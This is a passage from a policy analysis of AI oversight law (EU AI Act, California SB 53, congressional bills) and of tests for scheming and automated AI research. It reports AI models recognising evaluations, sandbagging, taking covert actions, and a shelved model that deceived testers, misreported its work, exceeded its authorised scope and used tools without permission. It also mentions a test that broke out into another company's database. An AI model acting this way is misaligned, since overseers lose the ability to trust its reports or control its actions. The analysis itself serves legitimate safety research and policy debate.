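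California's summaries go to an office where, according to Transformer, a single AI Science Advisor reviews them. They are confidential, which was a concession to the companies during negotiations over the bill. An advisor alarmed by a summary could alert the attorney general, but SB 53 gives nobody in the state government the power to order the developer to stop using the model.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees with IFP that the California and New York laws would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and thinks the same of Illinois's law. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did report it to the EU's AI Office. The European rules suit such an event better than the state laws do because they cover serious cybersecurity breaches at any stage of a model's life. OpenAI's report does not prove that the Act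 required one, since companies sometimes tell regulators more than they must.

### Does the EU AI Act reach internal use?

Lawyers can argue either way about whether the EU AI Act covers AI that a developer uses only internally. The argument that it does starts with the Act's two triggers, placing a system on the market and putting it into service. The Act defines the second to include supplying a system "for own use", which seems to describe a developer that uses its own AI.

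The largest models raise a complication because the Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that companies build around them. The scope clause mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market, so read literally, the rules for models would not apply to one kept internal. Supporters of the broader reading cite recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Almost any useful internal model would meet this description, since staff need to connect it to tools and data. But a recital can only help interpret the articles of an EU law and cannot override them.

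Opponents can also point to the exemptions for research. One covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. It gives little help to a developer whose staff already depend on the system, because that system is already in service. Another covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A developer might say that building better AI is science, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that speeding up the development of a commercial product is a different purpose.

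The broader reading seems stronger, because otherwise the words "for own use" would have little effect on the most powerful systems. But even if a court adopted that reading, a developer that kept a model inside the company would mainly have to give the AI Office a high-level description of its safety procedures, without the detailed test results that a release would require.

### California's first year and Washington's alternative

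*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. The checking is less developed, and the study finds that California still needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility of AI research without human researchers. Some basic choices are still open, including how detailed the companies' published frameworks should be. One author now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, so the people making those choices have probably read the study.

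Congress has passed nothing comparable. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, and would ban companies that refuse from deploying their models. But the ban would apply only when a company released a model outside the company, and officials would first have to know that the model existed.

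In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In principle, an external auditor could see more than California's adviser does. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would not be breaking the law.

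### Trade secrets, leaks and delay

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information from competitors. A report on how much computing power goes to internal models could reveal a developer's strategy, and mentioning a new model could alert rivals months before its release. Charnock and colleagues would delay or generalise what the public sees and give regulators the rest in confidence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier ai development* similarly proposes published safety cases for internal models, from which companies could redact sensitive passages. Banks, drug companies and nuclear operators already share confidential information with regulators. But regulators need secure premises and expert staff to handle it, and an office with one adviser is not ready to receive the AI industry's most valuable secrets.

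Leaks could also make the models less safe. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for disclosure about unreleased models while accepting that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models would help a thief, or a scheming model that managed to read it. Charnock and colleagues therefore say that a company can usually describe in public how it shapes a model's behaviour, but should share details of the safeguards meant to catch misbehaviour only with trusted reviewers, through secure channels. Having inspectors read the most sensitive documents on company premises would reduce the danger further. Scrutiny can also improve security. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company.

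Reporting alone should not slow research much. Most of the work is making the first inventory of internal models, and later reports can reuse test results that developers already produce, although Charnock and colleagues did not measure the staff time or money required. A power to suspend a model, by contrast, would delay research whenever a regulator used it, and the regulator would sometimes be wrong. A developer under such a rule could also fall behind one in a country without it. Disclosure could even speed up the race if a company learned that its rivals were shifting computing power to automated research and felt obliged to follow. The objection about delay and competition is much stronger than the one about paperwork, and the answer to it depends on how likely the disaster is.

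### Reasons apart from catastrophe

The July attack showed an ordinary reason for one part of internal oversight. Hugging Face could object to another company's test breaking into its database without any theory about superintelligence. Any business that keeps data online has the same interest in secure testing and prompt warnings, but that interest does not extend to quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk.

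Civil-liberties organisations have also taken up the subject, including the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that works on voting rights, the courts and the limits of government power. In September, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) urged the government to examine systemic failures with a view to meaningful regulation. A week later, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argued that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. An established group outside the AI safety movement is therefore calling for oversight of internal use. But the threat from rogue agents is the movement's own argument, so to that extent the Center adds its support without offering a new reason.

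Such groups could have their own reasons to support this oversight. One is concentrated power. If executives used a secret model to dominate an economy or an election, humans would still control the AI, but far too few people would hold power. Someone who thinks AI will never disobey its makers can still fear that outcome, and may fear it more, because an obedient model would be more useful for a takeover. Another reason is privacy. Musk has said that Grok will read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to choose what each person sees. A company could run a system like that entirely in-house.

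These reasons would support rules on who may use an internal model, who can change its instructions, what personal data it sees and how far it is ahead of public models. They would give much less support to tests for scheming. A company could satisfy a civil-liberties group by spreading access widely and keeping good logs of employees' actions, even if the model was badly misaligned. A weaker version of internal oversight therefore survives the removal test, with more monitoring of the people in charge of the models than of the models themselves.

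Internal use is also not a priority for every such group. In Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights, said that her organisation had not focused on AI that improves itself because it was concerned with people's experience of AI today. She did want developers to have more time for safety testing, so her group could plausibly support a bill on internal use that someone else had written, though it is not yet a group that would campaign for one.

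Some defenders of liberty would worry more about the regulator than about the company. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that nobody has said which agency will judge whether companies keep this year's voluntary commitments, or by what standard. It fears that a president could use such vague powers to punish a company for the opinions its models express. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, accepts that the security risks are real but warns against leaving control of frontier AI to intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. Oversight is supposed to prevent concentrations of power, but it might create one if it gives the government access to every company's best unreleased model.

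This makes the usual answer to the trade secrets objection, confidential reports to a government office, politically awkward. Confidentiality protects companies from their rivals, but it also keeps the public, and the groups that might support the law, from seeing what the office knows. SB 53 lets officials share the reports with the state legislature, which informs a few more people, and with the federal government, which will not reassure anyone who shares Cato's fears.

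## Tests for loss of control and scheming

An inspector with full access to an unreleased model still has to work out whether people can keep it under control. Researchers test both whether the model could act outside human control (a capability test) and whether it would (a propensity test). According to a House of Lords Library briefing, nobody knows how quickly the abilities that could undermine control will advance, or whether AI systems would use them.

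### Capability and propensity

A capability test checks whether a model can do the things a loss of control would involve, such as working alone for days, copying itself to another computer or improving its own code. Researchers give it good tools and try hard to make it succeed. If it still fails, its aims matter much less, because even a badly misaligned model would need these abilities to escape control.

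That reassurance can be false, because someone with better tools might draw more capability from the same model, or the model might sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability). It is also temporary. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI could no longer argue that its models were unable to leave a test environment.

For such models, the case for safety has to rest on propensity, or how the model tends to behave. Researchers put the model in a situation where breaking a rule or misreporting its work would help it finish a task, and they count how often it does so. A good score shows that the model rarely misbehaved in situations like those, but not why. The model may accept the limits set on it, or it may have missed the opportunity or recognised the test.

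### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction p of cases. The chance that n independent trials all turn out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 300 clean trials the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. A model that misbehaved in 1 per cent of cases would have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 300. If a company gave it 100,000 tasks a day, it would misbehave about 1,000 times a day. To bring the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million clean trials.

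Automation makes it practical to run many trials. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks. If all the trials had been independent and none had shown a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about one in 18,000. But independence is hard to achieve. Three hundred rewordings of one scenario may provide little more evidence than a single trial, and a single trial without a failure is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent.

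The trials also have to resemble real use, and this assumption is in more trouble.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that researchers are testing it. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only 30 of 300 clean trials then show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. The testers usually can't tell which 30 those are. If the model recognises every test, they learn nothing from 300 clean trials about its behaviour in real use.

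*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to one in psychology, where people act differently when they know they are being studied. It also points out that asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest that it is, which complicates research on the subject.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) still asked models whether records came from tests, but used a measure designed to limit the bias that asking can introduce. The study collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models then answered up to five questions about each record to judge which kind it was. The main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The score doesn't change if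 a question makes the model more suspicious of every record by the same amount.

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall. The developers have since released stronger models, so if the trend has continued, recognition is now better than these scores.

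Li and colleagues treat the score as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one by itself. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. In one experiment, six of the models mistook genuine conversations for tests about half the time. Models that suspicious might also behave cautiously in real use, which would make the problem a little less severe, but the questions may have created much of the suspicion.

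A model's awareness that it is being tested is harmless unless it changes what the model does. Earlier research left open whether it does, according to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 models whose weights anyone can download. The paper also warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

The best-known evidence that behaviour does change comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They tried to remove covert misbehaviour from two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, by teaching them written principles against covert action and training them to reason about those principles before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training and covered more than 180 situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3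 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

That would be a thirtyfold improvement if the tests represented real use. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, in the reasoning they wrote before acting. They took covert actions less often when the researchers increased this awareness and more often when the researchers reduced it. Some of the improvement therefore came from the models getting better at noticing tests, but the researchers could not determine how much.

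Other models show the same pattern. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of a test in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent by the end. They also cite later work by Apollo in which o3, after training that aimed only at capability, began to reason about how it was being assessed, so developers can't avoid the problem by leaving out safety training. Counting voiced suspicion gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

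Researchers can instead examine a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained simple detectors to find such signs in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Li and colleagues describe other experiments in which suppressing these signals changed how models behaved on safety tests. These methods require the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models.

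### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own alignment tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model used outside tools and services without permission.

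OpenAI reported that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had improved on the model before it in these same respects. Alignment evidently does not improve steadily from one version to the next, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model also completed complex tasks more reliably and was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping short of a full solution. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards persistence may also reward some overreach.

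The press accounts contain no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how much worse the model was or how strict OpenAI's standard was. Still, the propensity tests were not only for show, since they led the company to give up a major product launch.

OpenAI's next steps will be harder to assess. It plans to investigate the cause, keep the same base model and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. A later version may pass the tests that this one failed. Given what happened to o3, that pass would deserve less weight than the original failure, unless OpenAI used new tests and checked whether the model had recognised them as tests.

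### What the EU, California and Congress propose

The EU has the most detailed rules. The safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), overseen by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and other experts, requires developers of the most capable models to always assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

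AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts the compulsory list as an advance on companies' existing practice. The Code also addresses weaknesses in testing. Developers must examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, and use methods that minimise the risk of the model deceiving its testers. The Code's possible sources of risk include a model's ability to recognise when it is being evaluated. Testers get access to the model's written reasoning and, where appropriate, its internal activity. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, and an independent outside team must normally run some of them.

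A developer must reduce an unacceptable risk before proceeding, but the developer itself decides what is acceptable. It has to define risk levels by capability and may leave out propensity. It can also skip the outside team if it searches early for a qualified one and finds none, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty. Signing the Code is voluntary, though the duty to assess serious risks comes from the AI Act itself.

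California's SB 53 requires much less. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to models evading control, and the law requires each large developer's safety framework to cover the danger that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) interprets the framework requirement as a response to growing concern about systems that escape their controls. Neither clause requires a particular test. Developers must set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law does not mention propensity.

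A failed test need not become public either. In AGORA's text of the law, the duty to report deceptive models exempts tests designed to provoke deception. A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it releases the model. If it shelved the model, as OpenAI did, it would have to give California, at most, a confidential summary of the risk from using the model internally. The law originally covered more incidents, but a bill analysis for the California Legislature records amendments that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

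SB 53 bars developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they act reasonably and in good faith. This general rule might matter more than the law's specific ones. A company could break it by advertising clean test results while knowing that its model had recognised the tests.

In Congress, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the government do the testing. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Energy would set up a programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", a term that explicitly includes loss of control and scheming. It would use expert attackers and, where feasible, outside assessors and blind evaluations. A developer that refused to take part could not release its system and would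 pay at least $1 million a day.

The Act contains no approval step, although the magazine Reason (2025) described the programme as "testing and approval before deployment". A developer that took part and handed over what officials asked for could release its model even if the test results were alarming. The Act would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and to update it yearly. The plan would have to recommend licensing requirements, among other things, and the department would develop options as drastic as nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

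The bill was still only a proposal in February 2026, according to AGORA's entry for the Act.

### Cyber and weapons tests have stronger backers

The US government already tests AI models, but mostly for dangers other than loss of control and scheming. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Tests for these risks mainly measure what a model can do, or help a person do.

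The security officials who took an interest in Mythos are natural supporters of hacking tests, and their agencies have their own experts and budgets. No agency has a comparable interest in whether a model lies to its developer. If officials had to drop either a hacking test or a scheming test, several powerful departments would defend the hacking test.

Tests for loss of control partly overlap with tests for hacking, which helps win support for them. A model that can break into a hospital's network may also be able to escape from a laboratory's, so hacking tests cover part of what a capability test for loss of control would. Supporters of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill used this connection. A memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) listed loss of control alongside "weaponization by adversaries" among the subjects the programme would study.

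A few security specialists have gone further. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, treats loss of control as a matter of "indications and warning", the intelligence profession's term for watching for early signs of an attack. But no security agency has yet made scheming tests a condition of its support for anything. An army that used AI agents would have an ordinary reason to check that they followed orders, and it could do that when it bought them, without a law that covered every developer.

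### Is the science ready for a mandate?

One argument against compulsory tests is that loss of control has no agreed definition. Apollo Research, which designs scheming tests and has an interest in their use, complains that officials are being asked to act without a usable shared understanding of the term. Suppose an office agent ignores an instruction to write only in French. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, this is a "loss-of-control scenario" because the system has behaved contrary to its instructions. Under the EU Code, it would hardly count, since staff can still correct the agent or switch it off. SB 53 does not define loss of control. A federal programme that applied the Act's definition literally could fill its records with incidents of this kind.

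The measurements are also immature. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions, chosen for one model, could understate another's awareness by as much as 0.08 on their scale, which is more than the 0.05 difference between the oldest and newest OpenAI models in the study. A regulator that ranked companies by such a score might be ranking them by how well the questions suited their models.

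The usual reply is that a mandate would produce the missing data. This is the stated purpose of the Risk Evaluation Act, which *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, by MacKenzie, presents partly as a way to give federal oversight an empirical basis. The reply is convincing about access. Li and colleagues could question commercial models but not look inside them, and they had to use public conversations in place of the companies' real traffic. A law could require developers to provide access to the models' internals and to real traffic, along with results for models that never reach the market. The reply is less convincing about the science itself, because more runs of a test that models recognise would not reduce the main uncertainty.

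The value of a testing mandate depends heavily on how the law uses the results. If a law cleared any model with a low enough score, developers would have a strong reason to train for the test, and the work on o3 suggests they might get a low score partly by teaching models to spot tests. With today's methods, such a law could do more harm than good by giving false assurance. The science could be much less mature if the law instead required developers to run tests, publish the rates, report signs of evaluation awareness and investigate failures. The EU Code is close to this, and its standard can rise without new legislation because it requires methods that are at least "state-of-the-art".

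Even a failed test can be misleading. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it has noticed that its actions are simulated and can't hurt anyone. A regulator that blocked a model on such evidence would sometimes delay it needlessly. But the regulator could order another test within weeks, whereas a wrongly cleared model might already have millions of users by then.

### Would anyone else want these tests?

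The groups most enthusiastic about the Risk Evaluation Act are those most worried about catastrophe. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of human extinction, praises the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* for targeting the failures most likely to destroy civilisation. Hawley appealed to a broader audience. FedScoop quotes him on national security, civil liberties and labour protections. The bill's list of adverse incidents also includes "a significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. A union might welcome the mention of labour markets, but unemployment depends on how employers use a model, which a laboratory test for scheming does not measure.

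CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union among SB 53's supporters. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing service, so the union's support for the bill is little evidence of what it thought of the two clauses on control.

Since the incidents of 2026, state law enforcement has become a possible ally. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. His request goes well beyond testing, and he could plausibly make it on behalf of people whose websites or data the company's agents had reached. If other attorneys general did the same, they would bring powers that no safety organisation has.

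Business buyers of AI agents have the most obvious everyday interest in these tests. The faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra would trouble any customer, because an agent that exceeds its authority or misreports its work could delete files, spend money or hide an accounting mistake. Speeki's *The loss of control problem* presents loss of control to executives as an operational risk in systems that companies already use. But Speeki is a vendor with a commercial interest in that concern, so its article is weak evidence of demand, and there is little sign of buyers lobbying for compulsory tests.

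Their interest would in any case support only part of the provision. A firm whose agent processes invoices might tolerate one false report in a thousand. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 trials without a false report would satisfy it. Someone trying to rule out a one-in-a-million act of sabotage would need a thousand times as many trials, in stranger and more dangerous situations than the firm will ever meet. The firm also doesn't care about a model that only the developer uses, or about whether an agent would behave differently if it could escape for good. Buyers also want agents that persist when they hit an obstacle, so some would have preferred the bolder model that OpenAI withheld.

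Reliability tests for agents therefore pass the removal test, but tests for rare and deliberate deception still depend on catastrophic risk for their justification. A buyer can also get much of what it wants through a contract that requires test results or a refund, so it has little reason to fund a campaign for a federal testing programme.

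## Limits on automated AI research

The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations of a model. That works if a developer finishes a new model every few months, but not if it finishes one every week. Limits on automated AI research would keep the time between models long enough for people to test each one and act on the results.

### The feedback loop

AI research consists largely of choosing experiments, writing the code, running it on many chips and interpreting the results. AI models already write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the other work. When they do this work well, the company finds improvements sooner, such as a way to reach the same performance with less computing power. It builds these into its next model, which is a better researcher and may be cheaper to run, so the company can run more copies and find further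 improvements even sooner.

The people who check the work don't speed up as much as the research does. They have more results to examine and less time before the next model arrives. AI tools can help them, much as modern programming languages let people manage software they could never have written in machine code. But the reviewers then need a reason to trust tools that came out of the same research process they are reviewing.

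*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the IFP report that proposed 23 preparatory policies, distinguishes two dangers. Automation could make risks arrive sooner, and it could reduce human oversight. Losing time to prepare matters more in some fields than in others. If a new model can find flaws in software, its developer can let defenders use it first to repair them. Nobody can patch the human body against an engineered virus in the same way, so faster progress in biology would leave defenders further behind.

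### When the loop sustains itself

Suppose that the first round of improvement raises a company's research speed by g, and that each later round raises it by k times as much as the round before. The gain in round n is then

gₙ = g × k^(n−1)

If k is at least 1, each round yields at least as much improvement as the last, and the acceleration sustains itself. If k is less than 1, each round yields less than the last, and the total gain never exceeds g/(1 − k), however many rounds the company completes.

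If a company's first round lasts six months and raises its research speed by 20 per cent, later rounds will take less time, because every round involves the same amount of work.

| | Below the line (k = 0.5) | Above the line (k = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the first four rounds, as a percentage of the original speed | 20, 10, 5, 2.5 | 20, 24, 28.8, 34.6 |
| Research speed after ten rounds | 1.4 times the original | 6.2 times the original |
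| Length of the next round | 4.3 months | About 1 month |

A three-month safety review would end before the company finished its next model in the first case, but in the second the company would have finished three more models by then and almost a fourth.

The second case can't go on forever. Taken literally, the formula fits an infinite number of rounds into three years. In practice, k would eventually fall below 1 because the company would run short of computing power or easy-to-find ideas. The dispute is over how much more capable the models would become before that happened.

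Bottlenecks can keep k low even when AI does its part of the work very well. Suppose researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, and AI does the rest of the work ten times faster. Research then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, research would still be only twice as fast.

### Evidence of acceleration

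There is good evidence that AI is doing a growing share of AI research. By METR's measure, the length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled about every seven months over the long run, and faster since 2024. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's models now beat humans, given the same amount of time, at a task that involves speeding up model training.

The ability to choose worthwhile experiments is harder to measure. In one Anthropic project, models proposed and tested their own hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97 per cent, against 23 per cent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The result is impressive, but it covers a single problem with a clear score, and most research problems don't have one.

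Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, although people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In a simple forecast, METR projects that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

The evidence that all this speeds up progress is much weaker. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration. Its benchmarks suggest that its Mythos models began a steeper trend, but independent figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Fist and colleagues therefore consider rapid movement towards full automation fairly well supported, but its effect on the pace of progress much less understood. Full automation might only keep the present trend going.

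These findings are compatible, because a rising share of research led by AI doesn't reveal k. The share could go from 1 to 100 per cent at a company whose gains halved every round. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues, January 2026), the report of an expert workshop that CSET held in July 2025, describes two readings of the trend. Some observers see AI's growing part in research as a sign that full automation is coming, bringing rapid acceleration and a loss of human understanding. Others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Both groups would expect AI to do more of the research next year, so another rise in the share wouldn't settle the disagreement.

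An indicator is more useful if the two camps would predict different values for it. One candidate is the time a company takes to make successive improvements of equal size. If that time keeps falling while computing power and staff stay the same, the loop is gaining strength. Another is the gain in research speed from each generation of models. If one generation adds 20 points and the next adds 15, k is about 0.75. For oversight, the useful comparison is between how much checking the research needs and how much people do. Developers could work out all of these from internal records, but outsiders mostly can't.

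### Disclosure

The weakest rule would make developers report such figures. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a framework in October 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), describes how such a system could work.

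The proposal would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential reports every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated research. The proposal is based on American securities law, which requires listed companies to publish quarterly accounts and announce major events in between.

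The main measure would be the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each of four broad categories of research. Companies could supplement this with their own estimates, such as the number of human research hours the AI replaced. They would also report what proportion of the AI's output a person had examined. The government, or an accredited private examiner it sends, would check the filings against the company's records. The government could penalise false statements and missing records, but it could not penalise a company just for what it truthfully disclosed.

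A company could evade the measure of autonomy by having an engineer click "approve" before each batch of experiments. ARI's blueprint guards against this by judging whether oversight is meaningful, based on whether supervisors have enough information and a manageable volume of work. If ten reviewers each work eight hours a day and split 2,000 results, they have 2.4 minutes per result. If the AI doubles its output, they have 1.2 minutes, but the company can still truthfully report that a person examined every result.

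### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

A threshold rule attaches consequences to the measurements. Under ARI's blueprint, every developer would have to publish a safety framework stating the level of research automation at which it would act and the conditions under which it would stop. The developer would choose the tests, subject to a federal minimum. Government examiners would check that the framework was good enough and that the developer followed it. This would be considerably stronger than disclosure, because if the examiners and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they resolved the dispute.

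Fist and colleagues prefer officials to specify the dangerous research activities themselves and to set the thresholds in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power away from those activities, which could mean serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer. Progress under this version of "pacing" might still be much faster than today's, since the aim is only to prevent jumps the size of Mythos from happening every day.

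Developers can avoid a threshold most easily by raising it, and they can now revise their own safety commitments whenever they like. ARI would stop this with a rule that the minimum protection can never fall. Rules can also be updated too slowly. An official who set a threshold in February 2026 at Claude doing 25 per cent of Anthropic's research would have thought it remote, but Claude had passed it by August. A government that reviewed the standard once a year would have missed this.

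Thresholds also need trained staff and tests that mostly don't exist yet. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) analyses another blueprint for a federal framework and argues that the blueprint's obligations have to be met in sequence, with prerequisites it doesn't state. A threshold for automated research also has a prerequisite, because officials can't enforce it until they have a measure that two examiners would apply in the same way.

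### Caps on computing power or autonomy

A cap would set a limit that a company could not exceed, whatever safeguards it had. The regulator might limit the chip-hours that AI agents can use for research each month, or the time an agent can work before a person has to approve its next step. It could also reserve some actions for humans, such as starting a large training run.

Inspectors could check a company's reported computing power against data centre logs and electricity use. An autonomy cap would need closer supervision, because inspectors would have to read the agents' activity records and judge whether the approvals were real.

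A fixed cap on computing power allows more research as research becomes more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain that Apollo's primer assumed, the regulator would have to cut the allowance by two-thirds every year to hold research constant. Companies could also classify research as product development or move it to a foreign subsidiary. A time limit on each agent is even simpler to evade, because one agent can hand its unfinished work to another just before the limit, so the rule would have to apply to the whole project.

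### A ban until safeguards exist

Representative Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act is the strongest of the four rules. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, as well as models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human direction. Stan reports that a new federal agency would license the training and deployment of models, and that independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches or activity logs could face criminal penalties.

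The auditors would not rely on the company's quarterly reports, a large advantage over the ARI system. But they would still have to decide what counts as self-improvement. A company might use one model to design a different one and argue that neither had improved itself. It might also keep a person nominally in charge of each step. A definition that covered any AI contribution to a successor would close both loopholes but would also ban much of what the companies do every day.

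The length of the ban would depend on the new agency. A well-staffed agency might approve some research within months, but if Congress failed to fund one, the ban would have no obvious end. Because the agency would concentrate on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, the bill would have to make clear that other companies could not continue the research these four had stopped.

### The case against limits

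Opponents first point to the cures and inventions that faster AI research might produce. Suppose it would deliver, a year sooner, a treatment that prevents 1 per cent of the world's roughly 10 million annual cancer deaths. A limit that delayed the treatment by a year would then lead to about 100,000 more deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, in a world of 8 billion people, the limit would have to lower the chance of human extinction by one in 80,000. Someone who puts the risk from automated research at 1 per cent would accept the delay even if it removed only a small fraction of that risk, while someone who puts the risk at zero would see no benefit to weigh against the deaths.

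The calculation assumes that medical advances have to wait for better AI, which is only partly true. Companies could apply existing models to disease, as Thayer's pledge assumes. But a sufficiently better model might find a cure that no amount of work with existing ones would.

Limiting automated AI research would also cause commercial losses. Research that makes models cheaper to run benefits every customer, and a company that has spent billions on chips needs better products to pay for them. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) contrasts an alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to slow AI with a coalition that would strengthen American leadership and speed up adoption. Given the second group's goals, a limit on the most productive use of AI inside a company would be close to the worst rule Congress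 could choose.

Competition with China makes a purely American limit harder to defend. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a limit halves their pace. In the next year they would make six months of progress while Chinese companies made twelve, and the lead would be gone. President Trump has warned that burdensome regulation could make the United States lose the race, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Khanna's bill addresses this by asking the administration to seek enforceable agreements and targeted export controls. The controls might preserve some of the lead by slowing Chinese developers, but only an agreement that both countries could verify would bind them both.

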